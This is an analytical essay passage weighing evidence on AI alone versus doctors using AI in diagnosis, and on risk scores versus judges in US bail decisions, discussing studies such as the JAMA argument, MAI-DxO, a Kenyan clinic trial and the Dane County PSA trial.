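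A patient could try to correct a model's priorities by stating their own. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with four models on a cancer case and a heart disease case. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendations at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2. When Basu added patient values, such as preferring quality of life to length of life, every response acknowledged them, but the average rating moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, which the paper's discussion incorrectly gives as 3% to 7%.

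A small shift isn't necessarily a fault, since a patient's preference should make little difference when one treatment is clearly better. The direction of the shift matters more, and Gemini's ratings moved the way the patient's statement implied in only 62.5% of the relevant tests, while DeepSeek-R1's did so in all of them. This is a pilot study, with two cases, one run of each test and self-reported ratings. Still, it suggests that an assurance that a system has considered the patient's wishes is poor evidence that it has acted on them.

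The wording of a case can also change which values a model favours, much as it can with patients. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. When the case named an individual or a medical team as the decision-maker instead of a committee, the models more often chose options that served the patient's wishes and welfare. A hospital could therefore change the advice its patients get, perhaps unintentionally, by editing a line in the model's instructions.

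*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises a 2026 proposal by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues to test systems on a library of dilemmas and publish labels showing how they tend to choose. A label might show that a system tends to recommend intervention, or that an insurer has tuned it to save money. Labels would help hospitals compare products, but they would help a patient only if the hospital offered more than one.

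Chandak and colleagues found about as much variety among the 12 models as among the doctors. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another, whereas a hospital usually installs one system for everybody. Using several models would restore some of the variety, though someone would still have to pick the models and decide how to combine their answers.

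## AI alone against doctors who use AI

The Swedish breast screening trial did not test AI alone. In August 2026 four Americans argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that, in much of medicine, doctors who check an AI's work will soon make that work worse. The four were Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal.

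### The argument in JAMA

In the article opening that appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and his co-authors assert that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose their skills. They also hold that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is better than the two together, because doctors who try to correct it will add more errors than they remove. They predict that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some of this work without a doctor.

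Most of their evidence comes from head-to-head tests, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises. In 159 simulated consultations, doctors acting as judges approved of how Google's system AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's model o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 specialists in internal medicine did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a 2023 trial, one of the few with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under ordinary care.

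Two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Neal Khosla as writing that the company's mission was "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". These interests are a reason to look at which studies the authors left out, though they don't make the argument wrong.

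They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) objects that the studies they favour also used models that have since been replaced. They have a partial defence, because if an old model beats doctors, a newer one probably would too, whereas a draw with an old model is little evidence about its successors. But this reasoning would also let them dismiss any unfavourable result as soon as a newer model came out.

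### How well AI diagnoses

In October 2026, two months after the article, Microsoft researchers published stronger evidence on diagnosis in *Science*. They studied MAI-DxO, a program that runs several AI agents as a panel to propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next test. Both the program and the doctors it competed with had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, with a cost attached, and when to commit to a diagnosis.

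According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its diagnostic program MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors who could consult reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the program was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without textbooks or internet searches got 22% right.

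Letting doctors look things up raised their score by 14 percentage points. The *JAMA* article, however, relied on an earlier test of MAI-DxO, on 56 cases, in which the program was about four times as accurate as doctors who had no colleagues, books or internet, and few doctors work that way. Hospitals also normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team, and neither took part in the *Science* comparison. The 47-point gap is therefore better evidence of what a generalist can do alone than of what a patient with a rare disease would lose by going to a good hospital.

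The emergency cases are harder to dismiss, since generalists do see such patients. Accuracy again gives every error the same weight, but the doctors erred in 53% of these cases and the program in 20%, so the program's errors would have to be more than 2.6 times as bad on average for the doctors to have the lower expected loss. This is possible, because a careful doctor who is unsure will often rule out the most dangerous possibility first, but showing it would take a lot of evidence.

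The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from better underlying models, that Microsoft's panel method added to it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. A hospital that bought MAI-DxO with an older model therefore could not assume it would perform as well.

In another study in *Science*, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave the records of real emergency patients to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one case in which the model worked out from the records that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, could explain an inflamed heart. According to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), the model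 was accurate in 51 of 76 emergency cases (67.1%) and the physicians in 42 (55.3%). The nine-patient margin is small, and the model only had to read what people at the bedside had already found and recorded. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat such models as a source of second opinions until trials on current patients confirm the result.

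Taken together, these studies make it likely that current AI diagnoses better than a generalist when both work from the same written information. The claim that doctors should not intervene also requires evidence about how well doctors diagnose when they use AI.

### When a second opinion does harm

In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases, based on real patients, with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders scored the quality of the reasoning. The median score was 74% for doctors without the model, 76% for doctors with it, and 92% for the model alone, so the doctors gained little from a model that outscored them. GPT-4 is long out of date, and doctors' habits may have changed too. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 81% of doctors said they used AI in their work. A later trial by Goh's group, on decisions about patients' care,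 found that GPT-4 did help doctors.

The broadest evidence is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a more specific finding, that adding AI improved people's results where people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's results where the AI was better. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

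In most such experiments, though, people did better with AI advice than without it. A hospital that gives its doctors AI will therefore usually get better results than before, even if it could do better still by using AI alone. The experiments also tend to give the person and the AI the same information. A person can contribute more when they have information the AI lacks, as a doctor may after pressing on the patient's abdomen.

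#### The overruling condition

A doctor who reviews the answers of a more accurate AI can make the results worse by overruling correct ones. Suppose the only possible answers are ill and healthy, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The doctor sees the AI's answer and either accepts it, which changes nothing, or overrules it. Overruling turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, so the doctor improves the results only by being right in more than half of the overruled cases.

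Take an AI that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor who overrules it 80 times:

| Overruled cases the doctor gets right | Gets wrong | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 880 |
| 40 | 40 | 900 |
| 50 | 30 | 920 |

If the AI improves until it is right about 980 patients, it makes only 20 errors, so a doctor who still overrules it 80 times can be right in at most 20 of those cases. Even if the doctor catches every error, the other 60 changes introduce new ones, and the number of correct decisions falls to 940. In general, a doctor who overrules an AI in more than twice as many cases as it gets wrong will make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. Emanuel made this point to Southwick with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. It would make one error in 1,000 cases, so a doctor who overruled it three times would be bound to do harm.

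The doctor in this example is no worse than before, but the amount of overruling that made sense with the old system is too much with the new one. Doctors may not notice the change because nobody tells them right away which of their corrections were mistakes. About three quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. This distrust is strongest in highly trained experts.

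But the threshold of one half holds only when both errors are equally bad. Suppose a missed illness is as bad as 19 false alarms. A doctor who changes the AI's all-clear into a referral prevents harm equal to 19 false alarms if the patient is ill, and causes one false alarm if not. Adding referrals therefore reduces expected harm if the doctor is right more than one time in 20, whereas a doctor who cancels the AI's referrals has to be right more than 19 times in 20. An organisation that weighs the errors this way could let doctors add referrals freely but not cancel them, and its doctors could be wrong about most of the patients they added and still reduce expected harm. Whether human correction makes the system worse therefore depends partly on how bad a missed illness is, which Emanuel and his co-authors can't determine by counting correct diagnoses.

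With more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor who overrules the AI can replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. To do better than the AI alone, the doctor must be right more often than the AI in the cases where they overrule it.

#### What doctors did when they disagreed

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the two-answer condition. When the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer that both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person is right in most of the cases where they overrule the AI. The three researchers then counted what happened in seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

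| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overruling doctor was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy: risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy: inflamed bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
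| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The results fit the *JAMA* argument well. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than doctors alone, doctors using it scored higher than doctors alone but lower than the AI. In the three studies where doctors using AI beat both, doctors alone were at least as accurate as the AI.

Still, only two of the seven studies, the colorectal and spine studies, used a real AI. In the others researchers simulated it, presumably by choosing which answers would be wrong. The combination won in both studies with a real AI, beating the doctors by 3 points in one and 9 in the other, but in only one of the other five. Perhaps real software makes mistakes that doctors can recognise, such as mistaking a shadow for a fracture, and simulated software doesn't. Two studies are too few to tell, and the spine study was small.

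In the four studies where combining doctors with AI failed, Campagner and colleagues found that doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, mostly when the AI was right. This is evidence against the researchers' own suggestion that a very good AI sets a "dominance trap", in which doctors rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same stubbornness in ten datasets, four of them medical, with more than 41,000 human judgements. The AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of all cases, and people took its advice in only 34% of those. It wrongly disagreed in 13% of all cases, and people ignored it in 80% of those. Overall, people overruled the AI in roughly 24% of cases and were right in about 43% of those.

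One proposed method is to collect the person's answer and the AI's separately. If they match, that answer is used, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, but also in 53% of those in which it was wrong. These averages mean that the two people outvoted the AI correctly about as often as incorrectly, so the method would do about as well as the AI alone. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The method is a good way to limit the harm from human involvement where the law or the patient requires it, but it gives a hospital that cares only about accuracy little reason to keep people involved.

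Emanuel and his co-authors exempt radiology, where they accept that AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors. They compare the rest of medicine to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone were better than the best teams of people and computers. If medicine follows the same course, doctors using AI could be the best arrangement for a long time, as teams were in chess for up to twenty years. Chess differs from medicine, however, in having an undisputed definition of winning.

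### Losing the skill to check

The claim that AI will erode doctors' skills has some direct support. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors at these clinics found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patient mix or workload could explain some of the fall.

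If skill loss is real, it makes doctors worse at checking the AI, which supports the *JAMA* argument. It also makes AI alone look better by comparison, but patients don't benefit when the AI's lead grows only because doctors get worse. If an AI is right 90% of the time and doctors slip from 85% to 75%, the AI's lead triples from 5 to 15 percentage points, but the AI is no more accurate than before.

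It also leaves patients worse off when the AI isn't there. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those doctors would have to practise regularly by deciding real cases, including some the AI might have decided better. A hospital would have to accept slightly worse decisions on ordinary days to avoid much worse ones on the rare days without AI, and how far it should do so depends on how bad those rare days are likely to be.

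### Ranji's reply: steps of care are not outcomes

The physician Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects to what the studies measure. For decades, hospitals have tried to improve care by measuring its steps, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, on the assumption that better steps lead to healthier patients. Sometimes they do, but hospitals have adopted many of these measures on weak evidence, and the measures often miss what matters to patients, such as trust and communication.

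Ranji argues that tests of AI mostly score steps of this kind, and mostly on simulated patients. An AI might name the right disease without helping the patient if the treatment would have been the same anyway, the patient doesn't take the pills, or the illness would have passed by itself. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is generally hopeful about medical AI, similarly complained that the studies weren't based on real medical practice, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven".

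A correct diagnosis is a reasonable stand-in measure for the patient's health, because doctors can rarely treat a serious disease they haven't recognised. Trials can test how well diagnosis stands in for health in ordinary practice, and Ranji cites one that did.

### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma, because Kenya has few doctors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool called AI Consult in 16 of these clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part.

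The tool used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. It read the patient's record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a serious concern. Officers could ignore the signal. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, decided which treatments had failed. A treatment had failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm or a serious mistake such as a missed diagnosis.

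The panel also reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated those with AI higher. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater with AI for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. Yet treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it.

Those two percentages misleadingly make the tool look slightly harmful because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. When Agweyu and colleagues compared patients within the same clinics and allowed for differences between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so they couldn't rule out that the tool made no difference. In absolute terms, they estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range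 from 13 fewer to 1 more.

Any effect of the tool on treatment failure was probably modest, but the trial was too small to support Ranji's statement that there was none. Agweyu and colleagues planned for enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. On their assumptions, a trial of this size would detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% only about one time in three. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on these outcomes.

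Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Antibiotic prescriptions were no more appropriate with AI, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. A clinic manager who counts more than treatment failures could reasonably adopt the tool for the saving and the better notes, though other costs, such as maintaining the software, would reduce the saving.

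### Counting errors instead

An earlier study of almost the same tool had more favourable results. In 2025 Korom and colleagues reported on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) cites this as a randomised trial that shows the benefits of AI outside rich countries, but Agweyu and colleagues, whose team includes Korom, call it a quality-improvement study.

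Both studies can be right. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have something that gets better by itself, and a wrong antibiotic for a cold rarely sends anyone back within two weeks. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, may do their damage later.

The error count may partly reflect how complete the notes were. Physicians who judge a visit from its record can't see a question that the clinician asked but didn't write down. If AI prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, reviewers will find fewer errors even when the care was identical. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the fall in errors to more complete notes and closer adherence to standards. The fall may still reflect better care, but an error count is less reliable when the AI being tested also affects the notes that reviewers use.

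The study a health ministry should rely on depends on the outcome it wants to measure. Treatment failure within 14 days is closer to what patients care about, but it detects little of the harm that develops slowly. Counting errors in patient records also covers slow harm, but it relies on a reviewer's opinion of what should have happened. Agweyu and colleagues admit that nobody has settled on the right outcome measure for a general-purpose tool in a clinic that treats all kinds of conditions.

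### What the trial says about AI alone

The Kenyan trial had no AI-only group, so its result can't refute the *JAMA* argument, which is about AI alone. Some of the trial's details favour that argument. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

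The panel found the officers' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases. Even if they were wrong in all of those, their response was still unjustified in 521 (65%) of the 805 cases where they departed from the advice at least partly. By the panel's judgement, officers who departed from the advice were therefore right in about a third of cases at most. Emanuel and his co-authors could fairly say that the tool's good advice never reached many of the patients.

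That inference has limits. The panel again judged a step of care, the decisions, rather than patients' outcomes, and red alerts cover only the consultations where the AI objected. An officer may have had reasons that weren't in the record, such as knowing that the patient couldn't afford the recommended test. It is also unclear whether the AI would have had anything to work with without the officer, who examined the patient and typed in the findings.

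The trial has other limits, each of which would tend to make the measured benefit smaller than what a better tool could bring to a weaker clinic. GPT-4o was already behind the best models when the trial took place, and as of December 2026 it is several generations old. Penda Health audits its clinicians regularly, so they may have had less to gain than clinicians elsewhere. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other, and for a time a configuration error gave some of the comparison group access to the tool.

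A trial that could settle the matter would assign some patients to AI alone, some to a doctor alone and some to a doctor with AI, then compare their health outcomes. Emanuel agrees that such trials are needed and blames their shortage on the rules for liability, regulation and payment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study will follow. Microsoft is partnering with Beth Israel Deaconess on that study, which will involve real patients in the hospital's emergency department and wards.

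### The profession's answer

Doctors' organisations oppose using AI alone. The American College of Physicians wants AI to support doctors' decisions, not replace them. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasise this supportive role. In the week of the *JAMA* article, it published a framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, that keeps the doctor central. Some laws require a doctor to make the decision.

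In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the article by asking whether anybody with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. Whyte also called the practice of medicine an art and said that performing a diagnostic test is only part of it.

Patients' preferences count, but they may change with the facts. Someone who would choose a doctor today might choose differently after hearing that the AI misses half as many heart attacks. The point about the practice of medicine is a good objection to replacing doctors altogether, which Emanuel and his co-authors don't propose. They limit their claim to five tasks, accept that doctors will still operate and deliver babies, and expect medical schools to emphasize empathy more. If comforting a patient and choosing a drug are separate jobs, the same person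 needn't do both.

However, they may not be so separate. Under the AMA's framework, doctors balance risks according to each patient's preferences and goals. This is judgement in the economists' sense, and a system that prescribes whatever the guidelines recommend relies on somebody else's judgement. When researchers score treatment by whether it follows the guidelines, as in the fourth of the five tasks, an AI that advises a frail patient against a treatment they don't want could score lower. The AMA's case is stronger here than when it assumes that supervision makes AI safer, because the studies of overruling give that assumption little support. Like the Khoslas, the AMA has an interest in the answer, since its members earn their living from this work.

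Emanuel also conceded to Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. That could be a bias that patients would be better off without, or a real preference about how to weigh errors. If it is a real preference, an AI would need to cause noticeably fewer deaths than doctors before those patients called it better. People might stay away from a health service that ignored the preference.

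Regulators are beginning to face this choice. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI much as doctors are assessed. That would probably mean testing what the AI knows and how it handles cases, just as British ministers plan to judge self-driving cars by how they drive. Ranji's objection would apply to both approaches.

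The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that the best care will come from doctors with AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Even if he is right, AI alone may be the better choice for people who can't get care from a doctor who uses AI. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The benchmark for AI alone is a doctor who uses AI for a patient in Boston, but for many patients elsewhere it is a clinical officer, a long wait, or no care at all.

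## Bail: judges against risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge soon decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return or demand money bail, and many defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail. A miss is releasing someone who then skips court or commits a crime. A false alarm is setting bail for or jailing someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime. American judges make millions of these decisions a year, and in dozens of places they now see a risk score before deciding.

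### Outcomes that nobody can observe

If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Car crashes and cancers, by contrast, are usually discovered whether a person or a machine made the decision.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a student while advising a small lender. When an officer had approved a loan that the software recommended refusing, the repayment record showed which was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the software recommended approving, there was no repayment record to check. Data like these can test an algorithm only where it is stricter than people.

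Jailed defendants may differ from released ones with the same record, because judges see things that the records omit. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court, and jails the other 40 because they seem likely to run. If released, 16 of those 40 would have missed court. An analyst who applies the released group's 10% rate to everybody will predict that 10 defendants would miss court if an algorithm released all 100, when in fact 22 would.

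### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court. The algorithm builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

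New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so its judges saw similar defendants, though some judges were much stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the algorithm pick the 10 it rates riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people free, as many as under the strict judge. If fewer people in this group missed court than in the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. The comparison requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

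The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges. They had jailed extra defendants from every level of risk, not just the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges let go.

To estimate the gains for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to consider defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, so they repeated the simulation under different assumptions about them. They found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed a court date, so the largest gains work out like this:

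| Per 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 264 | 84 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed dates | 153 | 112 |

Each version of the algorithm improves on the judges in one column and matches them in the other. If the simulation is right, someone who cares only about these two numbers should prefer either version to the judges, however bad they think a missed court date is. Compared with the middle row, the last row has 111 fewer people in jail but 28 more missed dates, so it is better for anyone who thinks a missed date is less than about four times as bad as jailing a defendant.

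### What else judges might want

A judge may release a risky defendant by mistake, or because jail would leave the defendant's children without their only income. A researcher who counts only missed court dates would see both decisions as errors. The judge may be pursuing an aim that the algorithm leaves out, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the omitted payoff problem.

The researchers chose bail partly because judges have fewer aims to weigh than in sentencing. A sentence is meant to punish and deter as well as prevent crime, but New York law had bail judges consider chiefly whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers then tested other aims that judges might have had. The gains remained after they accounted for judges' possible concern for defendants with jobs or spouses. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities in jailing without losing these gains, and it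 reduced violent crime as well as missed court dates.

In another test, they trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting what defendants would do. Following this model's decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model keeps the judges' general habits but drops their unpredictable variations from case to case, so those variations seem to have done more harm than good. This is good evidence against the claim that judges pick up valuable signs of risk in the courtroom. It is weaker evidence about mercy, because a judge who made occasional exceptions out of compassion would also have more missed court dates than the model.

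The judges often erred by releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) take this as a sign that judges give too much weight to whatever stands out. A judge could reply that a person accused of a serious crime may do more harm if released, which is a reason to give more weight to a mistaken release even if it is less likely. But if that were the whole explanation, the judges should have done better than the algorithm at preventing violent crime, and they didn't.

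Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a later analysis of the same New York data by the economist Rambachan, who made fewer assumptions about what judges want. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Whether replacing them in all decisions also gave better results depended on what one assumed about the aims of bail policy.

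### The trial in Dane County

No judge in the New York study saw the algorithm's predictions. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test what happens when judges see a risk score.

The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It awards points for a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and it doesn't use race or sex. It separately rates the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. Each area that uses the PSA has its own decision table, which turns the ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County the recommendation was either release on a signed promise or cash bail.

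*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the score and the recommendation. The researchers also calculated both for the other half, but the judge didn't see them.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation both for release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
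| Both for cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge for release, recommendation for bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge for bail, recommendation for release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 76% of cases after seeing it and 70% without seeing it, so the score had only a small influence. The judge demanded cash in about one case in four, with or without the score. The decision table recommended cash in 36% of cases, and most disagreements were over defendants whom the judge released.

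### Cancelling out the unknown

The trial can't reveal how many false alarms the judge made in either group, because that would require knowing how people given bail would have behaved without it. It can reveal the difference between the groups, though. False alarms can be written as a subtraction:

false alarms = everyone who would have behaved well if released − those of them whom the judge released

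Nobody knows the first number on the right. But because chance decided which cases came with a score, it should be about the same in both groups, and it disappears when one group's false alarms are subtracted from the other's. Call it *G*, and suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, with these invented results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 680 |
| Released and misbehaved (misses) | 140 | 110 |
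| Released and behaved well | 560 | 570 |
| False alarms | *G* − 560 | *G* − 570 |

The score prevents 30 misses and 10 false alarms, whatever *G* is. D'Amour points out that a court needs only two figures for each group, the number released and the number of those who misbehaved. Many organisations already collect figures like these. With a weight for misses, these figures give the difference in expected loss.

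The method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave. It also assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. The second assumption is less certain, because a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to assess defendants the way the scoring system does, even when no score is provided. That would shrink the difference between decisions made with and without a score. An earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of this.

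Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score made no significant difference to misses, false alarms or total errors for any of the three kinds of misbehaviour. They also found no improvement among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants.

### The score without the judge

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the score alone, so comparing the judge with the score needs another approach. In the group where the judge didn't see the score, there were 195 cases in which the judge released someone for whom the table recommended bail, and the records show how they behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge set bail for someone whom the table would have released. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved without bail, but one can work out the best and worst possibilities.

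The score does best if all 89 would have behaved well. In that case the judge made 89 false alarms that the score would have avoided. If *k* of the other 195 people misbehaved, the judge also made *k* misses, while the score would have made 195 − *k* false alarms. The judge therefore made fewer errors if *k* was below 53, or 27% of the 195. Across the whole trial, 18% of defendants missed court, 25% were accused of a new crime and 5% of a violent one. So even on this assumption, the judge should make clearly fewer errors on violent crime. The comparisons for missed court dates and new crimes should be closer, especially since the score picks out riskier people.

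The full analysis, which uses both groups and allows for chance, gave much the same result. The score alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about violent crime and raised substantially more false alarms for all three outcomes, with no clear difference in misses. It was especially harsh on non-white defendants. The paper's introduction also reports significantly more total errors on missed court dates, but in its later results the judge is clearly better on that outcome only if a false alarm is at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss.

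Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine judges and risk scores. The best rule they found, which showed the judge a score only when all three risks were high, prevented just one error per 100 cases.

They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. The model is several generations old, and it received only the facts used for the PSA. They instructed it to release a defendant if the risk of needless jailing was "too high" and to set bail if the other risks were "too high", but didn't define "too high", so the model had to weigh the risks itself. This result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full case file and a stated threshold.

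All these findings come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) has since summarised the final report for the county.

### How bad a miss has to be

The judge's advantage over the score depends on the weight given to a miss:

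| What counts as a miss | The judge is clearly better if one miss is no worse than |
|---|---|
| Missing a court date | 0.6 false alarms |
| A new violent crime | 2.9 false alarms |

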